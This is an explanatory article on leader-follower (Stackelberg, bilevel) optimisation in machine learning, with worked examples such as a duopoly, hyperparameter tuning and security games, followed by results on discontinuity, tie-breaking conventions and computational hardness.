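# Leader-follower optimisation in machine learning: why it is hard and how implicit gradients are used

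## What is a leader-follower problem, and where does machine learning meet one?

In a leader-follower problem, the leader makes a choice, and the follower observes it and then does whatever is best for itself. Each party's result depends on both choices, so the leader has to work out beforehand how the follower will react. A road authority that sets tolls is in this position, because drivers see the tolls before they pick a route. So is an engineer who picks the settings for a training run and then has to use the resulting model. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934. Mathematicians call it a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation problem in which the solution of another optimisation problem appears as a constraint. They call the leader's problem the upper level and the follower's problem the lower level.

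In symbols, the leader chooses x and wants a cost f(x, y) to be small. The follower chooses y and wants a different cost, g(x, y), to be small. Either x or y may stand for a single number or for a list of millions. A best response, written y*(x), is a choice of y that makes g(x, y) as small as possible for the x that the leader has picked. Putting the best response into the leader's cost gives the leader's true objective,

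F(x) = f(x, y*(x)),

which depends on x alone. Many papers call F the hyper-objective. Some authors have the parties maximise profit or reward instead, which changes only a sign, since maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative. The formula does assume that the follower has a single best response to every x. If several choices tie, F(x) has no definite value until someone specifies how the follower breaks the tie.

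### Slopes and curvature

Most methods for such problems use the slope of F to search for a good x. When there are many variables, F has a slope for each one, and the gradient, written ∇F, is the list of these slopes. It points in the direction in which F rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers F. Gradient descent repeats that step. A stationary point is where the gradient is zero or, in practice, within a stated tolerance of zero. It can be the top of a hill as well as the bottom of a valley, so reaching one does not prove that F is as low as it can go.

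The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and it measures curvature, meaning how fast the slopes change. For a function of one variable, it is the second derivative. A function is strongly convex if it curves upwards by at least some fixed positive amount everywhere. For example, y² is strongly convex because its second derivative is 2 at every point. The exponential function e^y is not strongly convex, although it always curves upwards, because its curvature approaches zero as y decreases. It also has no minimum, whereas a strongly convex function has exactly one. So if g is strongly convex in y, the follower has exactly one best response, and without constraints the slope of g in y is zero there. Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues (2023), in *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization*, make this assumption for most of the problems they treat, because without it the gradient of F may not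 exist.

### Two firms in one market

Von Stackelberg studied duopolies, markets with two sellers. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot had analysed them in 1838, assuming that neither firm has an advantage over the other. Von Stackelberg asked what happens if one firm can anticipate its rival. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) works through both versions in general form. In a simple example, two firms sell the same good and have no costs. They produce quantities q₁ and q₂, and the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1 therefore earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂) and firm 2 earns q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂).

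Suppose the firms choose at the same time. For any given q₁, the slope of firm 2's profit in its own output is 12 − q₁ − 2q₂, which is zero at firm 2's best response, q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2. Firm 1's best response has the same form. Each output is a best response to the other only when both are 4. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16.

If firm 1 commits to its output first, firm 2's best-response formula stays the same, but firm 1 can substitute it into its own profit, which becomes q₁(12 − q₁ − (12 − q₁)/2), or 6q₁ − q₁²/2. The slope is 6 − q₁, so firm 1 does best by committing to 6. Firm 2 answers with 3, the price falls to 3, and the profits are 18 and 9. Salas's general formulas show that, with any straight-line demand curve and any constant unit cost below the highest price buyers would pay, the leader earns one-eighth more than under simultaneous play and the follower earns seven-sixteenths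 less.

| | q₁ | q₂ | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms choose at once | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Firm 1 commits first | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Firm 1 announces 6, then cuts its output | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

The last row shows why commitment matters. Once firm 2 has chosen 3, firm 1 would rather produce 4.5 than 6. If firm 2 expected this, it would not choose 3, so only a leader that cannot change its choice can earn the profit of 18.

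A leader also gains nothing from moving first if it ignores the follower's response. Suppose firm 1 starts at the good outcome, 6 against 3, and treats the rival's 3 as fixed. The slope of its profit appears to be 12 − 12 − 3 = −3, so it seems to be producing too much and cuts its output to 4.5. The rival responds with 3.75, firm 1 moves to 4.125, and each further round closes three-quarters of the remaining distance to 4. Both outputs converge to 4, the outcome of simultaneous play, where firm 1's profit is 16.

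Firm 1 overlooked that its rival cuts output by half a unit for each unit firm 1 adds, which keeps the price from falling as far. At an output of 6, this effect is worth 3 per extra unit, which exactly cancels the apparent slope of −3. At an output of 4, the apparent slope is zero, but the rival's response is still worth 2 per extra unit, so firm 1 should still produce more. In any leader-follower problem with smooth costs and a smooth best response, the gradient of F is likewise the sum of a direct term, which holds y fixed, and a response term, which accounts for how y*(x) changes with x.

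### Nash equilibrium and min-max problems

The outcome of 4 and 4 is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither party can gain by changing its own choice alone. The outcome of 6 and 3 is a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because firm 1 would gain by cutting back to 4.5 if firm 2 stayed at 3. For smooth costs without constraints, the two ideas differ in a single condition. Both require the slope of g in y to be zero, but a Nash equilibrium also requires the slope of f in x to be zero with y fixed, whereas a Stackelberg equilibrium requires the gradient of F to be zero. *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm for Computing Local Stackelberg Equilibria* (2026) draws this distinction explicitly. If two parties each run gradient descent on their own cost and treat the other's choice as fixed, they can stop only at points that meet the Nash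 conditions, even if the designer meant one party to lead.

When the follower's best response is always unique, an optimal commitment never leaves the leader worse off than a Nash equilibrium would, because the leader could always commit to its Nash choice and the follower would reply with its own. The follower has no such guarantee, and in the duopoly it loses 7. But the leader can also gain without making the follower worse off. In a tutorial example from Hong's *Bilevel Optimization* (2026), the leader minimises ½(x − 3)² + ½(y − 1)² and the follower minimises ½(y − x)², so the follower chooses y = x. Substituting this into the leader's objective gives F(x) = ½(x − 3)² + ½(x − 1)², which has its minimum value of 1 at x = 2. A leader that treats y as fixed chooses x = 3 instead, where F is 2. The follower's objective is zero in both cases.

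In a min-max problem, the follower's objective is the negative of the leader's, g = −f, so the follower maximises f. F(x) is then the largest value that f(x, y) can take for a given x, and the leader looks for the x that minimises it. *An Explicit Solution to the Multi-Level Programming Problem* (Bard and Falk, 1979) lists this as a special case. In machine learning the standard example is adversarial training, where x is a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and y is a small change to an image that makes the model misclassify it.

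Min-max problems are considerably easier than the general case, as Zhang and colleagues explain. Without constraints on y, the slope of g in y is zero at the best response. Since f is −g, the slope of f in y is also zero there. The response term multiplies that slope by the rate of change of y*(x), so it is zero too. The leader still has to measure its own slope at the follower's current best response, but it does not need to know how that response would shift.

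The order of play can still matter in a min-max problem. Suppose the leader chooses x to minimise (x − y)² and the follower chooses y to maximise it, with both x and y between 0 and 1. Moving first, the leader does best at x = ½, which gives a value of ¼. If it moved second, it could match the follower exactly and bring the value to 0. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), when both orders give the same value, the Stackelberg equilibria are exactly the saddle points, as Nash equilibria are called in zero-sum games. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) shows that in smooth zero-sum games every stable Nash equilibrium is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, at least locally. The duopoly shows that no similar guarantee holds when the two players' objectives are not exact opposites.

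### From economics to machine learning

Von Stackelberg's 1934 book, published in English in 2011 as *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, interested mainly economists for its first four decades. In 1973 Bracken and McGill introduced a similar structure to mathematical optimisation in *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints*, and applied it to military planning. The survey *Bilevel Learning*, by Grazzi, Pontil and colleagues, notes that their problem is not quite what the field now calls bilevel. In a 1977 World Bank study of Mexican agriculture, *Multi-level programming and development policy*, Candler and Norton asked both how an economy will react to a policy and which of the attainable results is best, two questions that economic planners had usually modelled separately. Grazzi and colleagues think Candler and Norton may have been the first to connect the mathematical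 problem with von Stackelberg, and credit them with the word "bilevel". Bard and Falk, however, credited Candler and another co-author, Townsley, with defining multi-level programming. Machine learning researchers came to the problem separately. Bengio, in 2000, and Chapelle and colleagues tuned the settings of learning algorithms with gradient methods that were bilevel, though not called that, and neither work mentions Stackelberg games. Kristin Bennett and co-authors made the link explicit in a series of papers between 2006 and 2010.

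### Outside agents and inner training runs

Followers in machine learning today fall into two groups, and the mathematics above is the same for both. Some are outside agents with their own aims. Loan applicants, for example, may change what they report once they learn what a classifier rewards. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) models such people as weighing the prediction they want against a penalty for straying from their true data. Attackers are another example. In the basic security game that Salas describes, a defender must protect several objects but can guard only one each day, so it commits to a probability of guarding each one, and the attacker watches for many days before striking. Hong lists patrols at Los Angeles airport and anti-poaching work as real uses of such models. In toll-setting, the follower is a population of drivers,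 each of whom minimises travel cost plus toll.

Other followers are inner training runs, which belong to the designer. The commonest case is hyperparameter tuning. Training adjusts a model's weights y to reduce the training loss g, which measures the model's error on the training data. The engineer then judges the model by its validation loss f, the error on data that training never touched. Hyperparameters x are the settings that training itself leaves alone, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights. Take a model with one weight, where the training data favour y = 3, the validation data favour y = 2, and x is the strength of the penalty:

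g(x, y) = ½(y − 3)² + ½xy², f(y) = ½(y − 2)².

The best response is y*(x) = 3/(1 + x), so a penalty of x = ½ brings the weight to 2, where the validation loss is zero. Because x does not appear in f, an engineer who held y fixed would see a slope of zero at every x and have no reason to change the penalty. The slope comes entirely from the response term. Grosse (2022) points out in his lecture notes, *Bilevel Optimization*, that this is usual for settings of this type, since the engineer measures validation loss without the penalty.

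The engineer could choose the weights y to minimise f directly, but deliberately accepts the hierarchy because, with many weights, doing so would amount to training on the validation data, which could then no longer serve as a test. Meta-learning has the same structure. Here x is a set of starting weights for many tasks, y is the weights for each task after a little further training, and the engineer wants to choose x so that this further training goes well. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes curriculum design in similar terms, with a teacher who commits to a distribution of tasks and a student whose best response is to learn from them.

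The difference between the two groups matters because a designer can inspect and alter only an inner training run. The designer wrote g and can compute its value, gradient and curvature at any point. They can also repeat the run, stop it early or change g. Zhang and colleagues mention one such change, adding a multiple of the squared size of y to make g strongly convex. If several sets of weights fit the training data equally well, the designer can choose the one with the lowest validation loss. Errors in y*(x) in an inner training run therefore come mostly from the computation, and more computing can usually reduce them.

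When the follower is an outside agent, the leader has to guess g. Salas notes that one can read any bilevel problem as the leader's problem alone, with a model of the follower inside it, and this seems the most accurate reading for outside agents. More computing gives a more exact gradient of F, but F is only as good as the model of the follower. With a bad model, the leader can lose more than it would have gained by anticipating the follower correctly. Suppose firm 1 commits to 6 because it believes its rival will drop to 3, but the rival stays at 4. The price falls to 2 and firm 1 earns 12, when it would have earned 16 by not trying to lead. A leader can also learn about its followers by playing against them repeatedly, but it then has to balance what it learns from a move against what it earns from it, as *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) describes.

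Whether the follower is a person or a program does not determine how much the leader can know about it or control it. In data poisoning, an attacker plants corrupted examples in someone else's training data. Grazzi and colleagues treat the attacker as the leader and the victim's training run as the follower. This follower is an ordinary training algorithm, but the attacker can only model it and cannot change it. In adversarial training the roles are reversed, and the model's designer leads while a simulated attacker follows. The designer runs this attacker on its own machines and can inspect it in every detail, but the people who attack the model after its release may behave quite differently.

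## Why can a small change by the leader make the outcome jump?

In the duopoly, firm 2 cut its output by half a unit for each unit that firm 1 added, so a small change by the leader always caused a small response. Many followers instead choose between alternatives. A driver with two routes takes whichever costs less in total, and raising a toll by one cent can make the driver switch routes. The leader's true objective, F(x) = f(x, y*(x)), can therefore jump even though f and g are both smooth.

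### A follower that switches

Suppose the leader picks x to minimise x² + y, and the follower then picks y between 0 and 1 to minimise xy. If x is negative, a larger y lowers the follower's cost, so it picks 1. If x is positive, it picks 0. At x = 0, every y from 0 to 1 is a best response because the follower's cost is always zero. The leader's cost F(x) is therefore x² + 1 when x is negative and x² when x is positive, so it drops by 1 as x rises past zero.

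Gradient descent cannot detect this drop, because the response is constant on either side of zero. The response term is therefore zero there, and the slope of F is 2x. If the leader starts at x = −1 and each step is one-tenth of the slope, it moves to −0.8, then −0.64, and approaches zero without crossing it. F settles at 1, although it is only ¼ at x = ½. Steps longer than half the slope would carry x across zero, but F would fall only by luck, since the slopes would be the same if F jumped up there instead. Hong also derives a zero response term for any follower variable held firmly at the edge of its allowed range, because a small change in x does not move the variable off the edge.

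Descent can also carry the leader across a jump. *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (Stein and Zemkoho, 2026) keeps the same follower but has the leader minimise x + y, with x between a negative lower limit and 1. The slope of F is now 1 on both sides of zero, so descent always moves left. Suppose the lower limit is −½ and the leader starts on the right. F falls almost to 0, jumps to nearly 1 as x crosses zero, and then falls to ½ at x = −½, where descent ends. The leader would have done better to stop just before the jump. If the lower limit is −2, the slopes near zero are the same, but descent ends at F = −1, which is the best the leader can do.

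### Breaking ties for or against the leader

In the first example, F(0) depends on how the follower breaks its tie. Under the optimistic convention, the follower picks whichever of its best responses is best for the leader, so F(0) = 0. Under the pessimistic convention, it picks whichever is worst for the leader, so F(0) = 1. Everywhere else the follower has a single best response, so the conventions agree.

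| x | Best responses | Optimistic F(x) | Pessimistic F(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| −0.01 | 1 | 1.0001 | 1.0001 |
| 0 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The optimistic problem has a solution at x = 0, but the pessimistic problem has none. In the pessimistic problem, the leader's objective is 1 at x = 0, more than 1 for any negative x, and x² for any positive x. The leader can always lower x² by halving x, so the objective can get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it. Salas makes the same point with a mirror image of this example.

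In practice, a pessimistic leader could choose x = 0.01 and incur a cost of 0.0001. But optimisation routinely takes limits, which is dangerous here because the choices 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on get steadily better yet converge to 0, where the cost is 1.

The optimistic solution is fragile for a related reason. Suppose the leader's model is slightly wrong and the follower actually minimises (x − 0.01)y. At x = 0, the follower then picks y = 1, and the leader's loss is 1 instead of 0. If the leader had chosen x = 0.1, its loss would be 0.01 under either version of the follower. When the leader has to guess an outside agent's objective, accepting a slightly higher loss than the optimistic optimum can protect it from a much larger one.

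Hong recommends the optimistic convention when the leader controls the follower, as in hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning, and the pessimistic one when the leader needs a worst-case guarantee, as in security games. In a security game where the two objectives are exact opposites, the conventions coincide, because responses that tie for the follower also tie for the leader. Stein and Zemkoho also describe a compromise called partial cooperation, in which the leader minimises a weighted average of the optimistic and pessimistic values. In the example, any positive weight on the pessimistic value makes F(0) positive, so the problem again has no minimum.

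An advantage of the optimistic convention is that F always attains its minimum over a closed and bounded set, provided that f and g are continuous and the follower chooses from a fixed set that is bounded and closed, meaning that it includes its own edges. To see why, take a sequence of leader's choices converging to x, and best responses to them converging to some y. Each response gives the follower an objective value no higher than any alternative would, and this inequality still holds in the limit, so y is a best response to x. An optimistic follower could therefore choose y at x, so F(x) is no higher than the objective value that the leader approaches along the sequence. This makes F lower semicontinuous: its value at a point is never above a value that it approaches nearby, so at a jump it takes the lower level. Lower semicontinuity guarantees that the minimum is attained.

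At a jump, the pessimistic F takes the higher value, so it may not attain a minimum. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gives an extra condition that guarantees one. Every best response to x must also be a limit of best responses to nearby choices, from whichever direction the leader approaches x. The example fails this condition because y = 1 is a best response at zero but not a limit of best responses from the right. The review also describes the pessimistic problem as having three levels in effect, because a search for the tied response that is worst for the leader comes between the follower's minimisation and the leader's.

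Salas points out that fully linear problems always have solutions if the leader's choice can affect the follower's constraints but not its objective. In the example, x multiplies y in the follower's objective, so changing the sign of x reverses the follower's preference over y.

### How irregular F can be

F can be much more irregular than a function with one jump. In *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025) prove that the optimistic F can exactly equal any lower semicontinuous function H, of any number of variables, whose domain is closed and nonempty. The domain is the set of points where H is finite. H may equal +∞ at other points, which means that the leader cannot choose them. The result holds even when the costs f and g must have derivatives of every order and the follower has only three variables and no constraints.

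The proof uses the region on and above the graph of H, meaning all pairs (x, t) with t ≥ H(x). This region is closed because H is lower semicontinuous. By a theorem of Hassler Whitney, every closed set has a smooth function that is zero on the set and nowhere else. For the half-line t ≥ 0, one such function is e^(1/t) when t is negative and 0 otherwise. If w(x, t) is such a function for the region above H, and the follower chooses t to minimise w(x, t)², then its best responses are all the values t ≥ H(x). The leader's cost is t, so an optimistic follower picks the lowest of these values, H(x).

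The follower's other two variables, u and v, handle points outside the domain. Whitney's theorem also supplies a smooth function k(x) that is zero exactly on the domain, and the follower's objective also includes the terms (k(x)u)² + (1 − uv)². Inside the domain, u = v = 1 makes both terms zero. Outside it, the follower can push their sum towards zero by making u tiny and setting v = 1/u, but the sum never reaches zero, so the follower has no best response and F is +∞ by convention.

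Bolte and colleagues list some functions that can arise this way. The Weierstrass function is continuous but has no slope anywhere. The Cantor staircase climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero at almost every point, so a gradient method would almost always get no direction from the slope, as happened to the left of zero in the first example. Smoothness of f and g alone therefore guarantees almost nothing about F. However, this is a worst-case result, and Whitney's functions are unlike any training loss an engineer would write down.

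For that reason the paper also restricts f and g to polynomials. F is then always semi-algebraic, meaning that a finite number of polynomial equations and inequalities describe its graph. This rules out the Weierstrass function and the staircase but not jumps. If the follower is unconstrained, every semi-algebraic function is the F of some polynomial problem. If each of the follower's variables has to stay within a bounded interval, the possible optimistic F are exactly the semi-algebraic functions that are lower semicontinuous and bounded on every bounded region. For pessimistic followers in bounded intervals the same holds with the upper level at each jump in place of the lower. (The paper's separate result on computing time belongs with the question of how hard the leader's best choice is to find.)

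### Convex followers

A function is convex if it never curves downwards, so a straight line is convex. Convexity makes the follower's problem much easier, because any local minimum is then a global one, but it helps the leader little. The follower's problem in the first example is already convex, because xy is a straight line in y.

Bolte and colleagues show that every piecewise polynomial function is the F of some polynomial problem with a convex follower. Such a function divides the space of x into finitely many regions with polynomial boundaries and follows a different polynomial in each, and it can jump between regions. If the follower's variables must stay in bounded intervals, F can still be any lower semicontinuous piecewise polynomial function. If the convex follower's feasible set can instead be any closed, bounded and convex semi-algebraic set, the possible F are the same as when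 the variables stay in bounded intervals but the follower's problem need not be convex.

The building block is a switch. In the simplest version, the follower picks w between 0 and 1 and any number z to minimise (1 − xz)² − xw, which is convex in w and z. The leader's cost contains the product xzw.

- If x is positive, the follower picks w = 1 and z = 1/x, and the product is 1.
- If x is negative, it picks w = 0, and the product is 0.
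- If x is zero, the follower is indifferent to everything, but the product is 0 regardless.

Adding up polynomials multiplied by such switches gives any piecewise polynomial function. The jump in this version does not depend on how the follower breaks ties, because all its best responses give the leader the same objective value. If the leader minimises x² + 1 − xzw, then F is x² + 1 for x ≤ 0 and x² for x > 0, so even the optimistic problem has no minimum. The earlier guarantee does not apply because the follower's choices are unbounded, with z = 1/x growing without limit as x approaches zero.

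The follower can have many best responses without the outcome jumping. If the follower picks two numbers to minimise (y₁ + y₂ − x)², its best responses form a line that shifts gradually as x changes. Li (2024), in *Accelerated Fully First-Order Methods for Bilevel and Minimax Optimization*, finds the leader's problem intractable in general when the follower's problem is merely convex, and identifies conditions under which F is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in x. One condition is a weak sharp minimum, which requires the follower's excess cost to grow at least in proportion to its distance from the nearest best response, with the same constant of proportionality for every x. The first example does not meet this condition. For negative x, the excess cost of choosing y instead of 1 is |x| times the distance between them. Since |x| shrinks to zero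 at the jump, the follower's options have nearly equal costs just before it switches.

### What strong convexity restores

Suppose the follower in the first example minimises xy + 0.05y², which is strongly convex in y. Its best response is still 1 when x is below −0.1 and 0 when x is positive, but in between it is −10x, so a steep ramp replaces the jump. The follower now has a single best response for every x, and F is continuous, with a minimum of 0 at x = 0. Gradient descent from −1, with the same step size as before, reaches the ramp after eleven steps. The slope there is about −10, so the next step takes x to 0.93, and x then decreases to zero.

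The ramp still has corners because the follower's variable has limits. Without constraints, and with costs whose second and third derivatives are suitably well behaved, Li proves the stronger result that the best response and the gradient of F are both Lipschitz. The bound on how quickly F's gradient can change grows like κ³, where κ is the ratio of the fastest rate at which the gradients of f and g can change to the follower's guaranteed curvature. If that curvature is ten times weaker, the bound can be a thousand times larger. In the example, replacing 0.05 with 0.005 makes the ramp ten times steeper.

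F can be non-convex in x even when the follower's objective is strongly convex in y. If the leader in the ramp example minimises (x + ½)² + y instead, descent from the left stops at x = −½, where the cost is 1, and never reaches the ramp that lowers the cost to ¼ at x = 0. This can happen even when the follower's problem has no limits or ramps. Let g(x, y) = ½(y − sin x)² and f(x, y) = y. The follower's curvature is 1 everywhere and its single best response, sin x, changes smoothly, but F(x) = sin x has infinitely many local minima. These are equally good, but if we add x²/100 to the leader's cost, the minimum near x = −1.5 has a cost of −0.98 and the one near x = 4.6 has a cost of −0.78. The starting point determines which minimum descent reaches.

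If we replace the sine with any smooth function r(x), F becomes r(x). A strongly convex follower therefore removes the jumps, but the leader's problem is still as general as ordinary smooth minimisation.

Even simple tuning problems lose convexity. In the one-weight example of hyperparameter tuning, the best response to a penalty x was 3/(1 + x), and F(x) = ½(3/(1 + x) − 2)². Both losses are quadratic in the weight, yet F is concave for every x above 1.25 and flattens out as the penalty grows, with a slope of 0.006 at x = 29. A search that started there and treated slopes below 0.01 as zero would stop immediately with a validation loss of 1.8, although x = ½ brings the loss to zero.

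## How hard is it to find the leader's best choice?

The difficulty depends mostly on the follower's problem. If the follower picks from a short list of actions, a computer can find the leader's best choice quickly, even though F jumps. If the follower solves an optimisation problem with many variables, no known method is fast on every instance, even when all the costs are linear.

### Committing to a lottery

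In an example game, the leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff and then the follower's. Each player wants a high payoff, so the leader's cost is the negative of its payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at once, the leader plays top, which earns one more than bottom in either column. The follower's best response is left, so the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to bottom first, the follower prefers right and the leader gets 3.

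The leader can do better still by committing to a lottery. Suppose it plays top with probability p, and the follower knows p but not the result of the draw. On average, left earns the follower p and right earns it 1 − p, so the follower picks right when p is below ½. The leader then averages 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which rises to 3.5 at p = ½. Above ½, the follower switches to left and the leader averages 1 + p, which is never more than 2.

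At p = ½ the follower is indifferent, so the leader gets 3.5 only under the optimistic assumption. A pessimistic leader would expect 1.5 there, but it could commit to p = 0.49 and get 3.49. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) describe the optimistic version, called strong Stackelberg equilibrium, as the typical solution concept in research on security games. The usual justification is that a tiny change in the leader's probabilities makes the follower strictly prefer the response the leader wants.

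Conitzer and Sandholm gave a general method in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2006). For each follower action, the leader finds the best lottery that makes the follower willing to take that action. The leader's average payoff is linear in the probabilities, and so are the constraints that the action give the follower at least as high an average payoff as each alternative. Each search is therefore a linear program, meaning the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. The leader solves one program per follower action and keeps the best result. In the example, the program for left gives 2 and the program for right gives 3.5. The jump at p = ½ is not a problem because the follower's action is fixed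 within each program.

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr point out in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* that, for two-player games in general, finding the leader's best choice is easier than computing a Nash equilibrium. But Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that the problem becomes NP-hard (explained below) if a third player joins or if the leader does not know which of several types of follower it faces. When the type is unknown, the leader must use the same lottery against every type, and the simple method needs a linear program for each combination of responses. With ten types and five actions each, that is nearly ten million linear programs.

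In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) let the leader also promise payments that depend on the outcome. They again find efficient algorithms for some cases and show that others are NP-hard. Payments would not help in the two-by-two game, because for each unit of probability that p rises above ½, the leader would gain one unit but have to pay two to keep the follower on right.

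### Linear costs on both levels

In the subset sum problem, we are given a list of whole numbers and must decide whether some subset of them adds up to a target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 9, the answer is yes, and 3 + 6 proves it. Checking such a proof is quick, but the number of subsets doubles with each number added to the list. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Subset sum is NP-complete. Most researchers expect that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method, but this depends on the open question of whether P equals NP.

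Jeroslow proved in 1985 that leader-follower problems are NP-hard even when every cost and constraint is linear. The yes-or-no version of such a problem is whether the leader can bring its cost down to a given threshold. Salas explains a later proof by Ben-Ayed and Blair that uses a simple follower. For a given x between 0 and 1, the follower makes y as large as possible subject to y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x. Its best response is the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. A leader whose cost rises with y therefore has a reason to make a yes-or-no choice by setting x to 0 or 1, even though the constraints allow fractions.

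Ben-Ayed and Blair used this follower to encode the knapsack problem, but subset sum is a shorter example. Suppose the leader chooses three numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfy 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ = 9, the follower responds to each as above, and the leader minimises y₁ + y₂ + y₃. The minimum is zero, at x = (1, 0, 1), which selects 3 and 6, and these add up to 9. If the target is 10 instead, no subset of 3, 5 and 6 adds up to it, and the minimum is 1/6, at x = (0, 1, 5/6). An algorithm that always solved the leader's problem quickly could therefore solve subset sum quickly too.

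The leader in this example minimises what the follower maximises, so even linear min-max problems are NP-hard. Hansen, Jaumard and Savard proved a stronger version of this result in 1992, which holds even if all the numbers in the problem are small. In unconstrained min-max problems the response term vanishes, but here it does not, because the leader's choice moves the follower's constraints. F falls towards the corners, where every x is 0 or 1. With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ corners.

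Buchheim (2023) proved in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* that the linear problem is no harder than NP-complete. Each constraint in the follower's linear program has a multiplier, which measures how much the follower would gain if the constraint were loosened slightly. A permitted choice y is optimal exactly when some non-negative multipliers satisfy certain linear equations and, for every constraint, either the multiplier is zero or the constraint has no slack. Given a list of which alternative holds for each constraint, finding the leader's best x is an ordinary linear program, so the list serves as a proof that can be checked in polynomial time.

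Exact solvers search through these lists. A follower with 30 constraints has about a billion lists, but a method called branch-and-bound rarely needs to try them all, although in the worst case it does. As Salas describes it, the solver first ignores the either-or conditions and solves the remaining linear program. If the solution breaks one of the conditions, the solver splits the problem into two branches, imposes one alternative in each, and repeats. It can drop a branch if it has already found a solution that meets every condition and has an objective value at least as good as the branch's, because adding conditions cannot improve the branch's value.

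An older approach adds a 0-or-1 variable for each condition and passes the problem to a commercial solver such as Gurobi. It needs a constant, M, at least as large as any price or slack that might matter. If M is too small, the solver may miss the true optimum, and Kleinert and co-authors showed in 2020 that no polynomial-time method can check whether a given M is large enough unless P = NP. Buchheim shows how to compute a valid M efficiently. Salas concludes from this that the approach is usable in practice, but Prokopyev and Ralphs (2024), in *On the Complexity of Finding Locally Optimal Solutions in Bilevel Linear Optimization*, call the resulting M impractically large. Their caution seems right, because solvers work with limited precision and the other numbers can be lost to rounding when M is very large.

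### A leader with a single number to choose

*Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) proved that the linear problem remains NP-complete even when the leader picks only one number x between 0 and 1 and has no other constraints. The difficulty therefore does not depend on the leader having many variables.

In their construction, the follower reads a string of yes-or-no answers from the base-3 digits of the leader's number, x. The first answer is 0 if x is at most 1/3 and 1 if x is at least 2/3, with a ramp from 0 to 1 in between. The follower then stretches the third containing x to fill the whole interval and reads the next answer in the same way. For x = 20/27, the answers are 1, 0, 1. Further follower variables compute whether the answers make a given logical formula true. The leader's cost is −1 if they do and 0 if they do not, plus a penalty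 if x lands on a ramp at any step. Finding the best x therefore means finding answers that satisfy the formula, which is the NP-complete satisfiability problem. Because the lowest cost is always either −1 or 0, even estimating it roughly is NP-hard.

Here F is a continuous function of one variable, made of straight pieces. Minimising it by trying a fine grid of values is impractical, because even 40 answers divide the interval into about 10¹⁹ parts.

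Limiting the follower's problem makes the leader's best choice easier to find. Deng proved in 1998 that the linear problem takes only polynomial time if the number of follower variables is fixed, and the same holds for a fixed number of follower constraints. Setting a fixed number of tolls on a road network also takes polynomial time, because the follower's problem has a special structure. But Sugishita and Carvalho show that setting even a single price is NP-complete for a general linear follower.

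### Settling for a local optimum

If the best choice is too hard to find, the leader might accept one that no small change improves. In an example from Prokopyev and Ralphs, with the objective's sign reversed to make it a cost, the leader minimises 1.5y − x and the follower again responds with the smaller of x and 1 − x. The leader's cost is 0 at x = 0, rises to ¼ at x = ½ and falls to −1 at x = 1. So x = 0 is a local optimum, and descent from anywhere below ½ ends there.

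With many variables, even local optima are hard to recognise. Vicente, Savard and Júdice proved in *Descent Approaches for Quadratic Bilevel Programming* (1992) that checking whether a given point is locally optimal is NP-hard. This left open whether a local optimum could always be found efficiently. Prokopyev and Ralphs have since proved that, for any constant c, it is NP-hard even to find a point within distance cⁿ of a local optimum, where n is the number of variables.

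The proof adapts a construction that Ahmadi and Zhang devised for quadratic functions. It turns a network of points and links into a problem in which the leader chooses from an enormous region. If the network has no group of more than k points without links between them, the only local optimum is at the origin; otherwise, every local optimum lies on the distant boundary. Finding a point even roughly near a local optimum is therefore enough to decide whether such a group exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

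These results are not limited to leader-follower problems, since Ahmadi and Zhang's quadratic problem has only one level. They also do not apply when the leader has a single variable. In that case, Sugishita and Carvalho find a local optimum by repeatedly halving an interval. They compute the slope of F on both sides of the midpoint, keep the half towards which F falls, and stop when the interval can contain only one possible corner of F. The number of halvings grows polynomially, even though the number of pieces of F can grow exponentially.

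### One level above NP

The short proof for linear problems worked because prices can certify that the follower's choice is optimal. If the follower must choose whole numbers, no such short certificate is known in general. Confirming that y is a best response then requires ruling out every alternative, which may itself be NP-hard.

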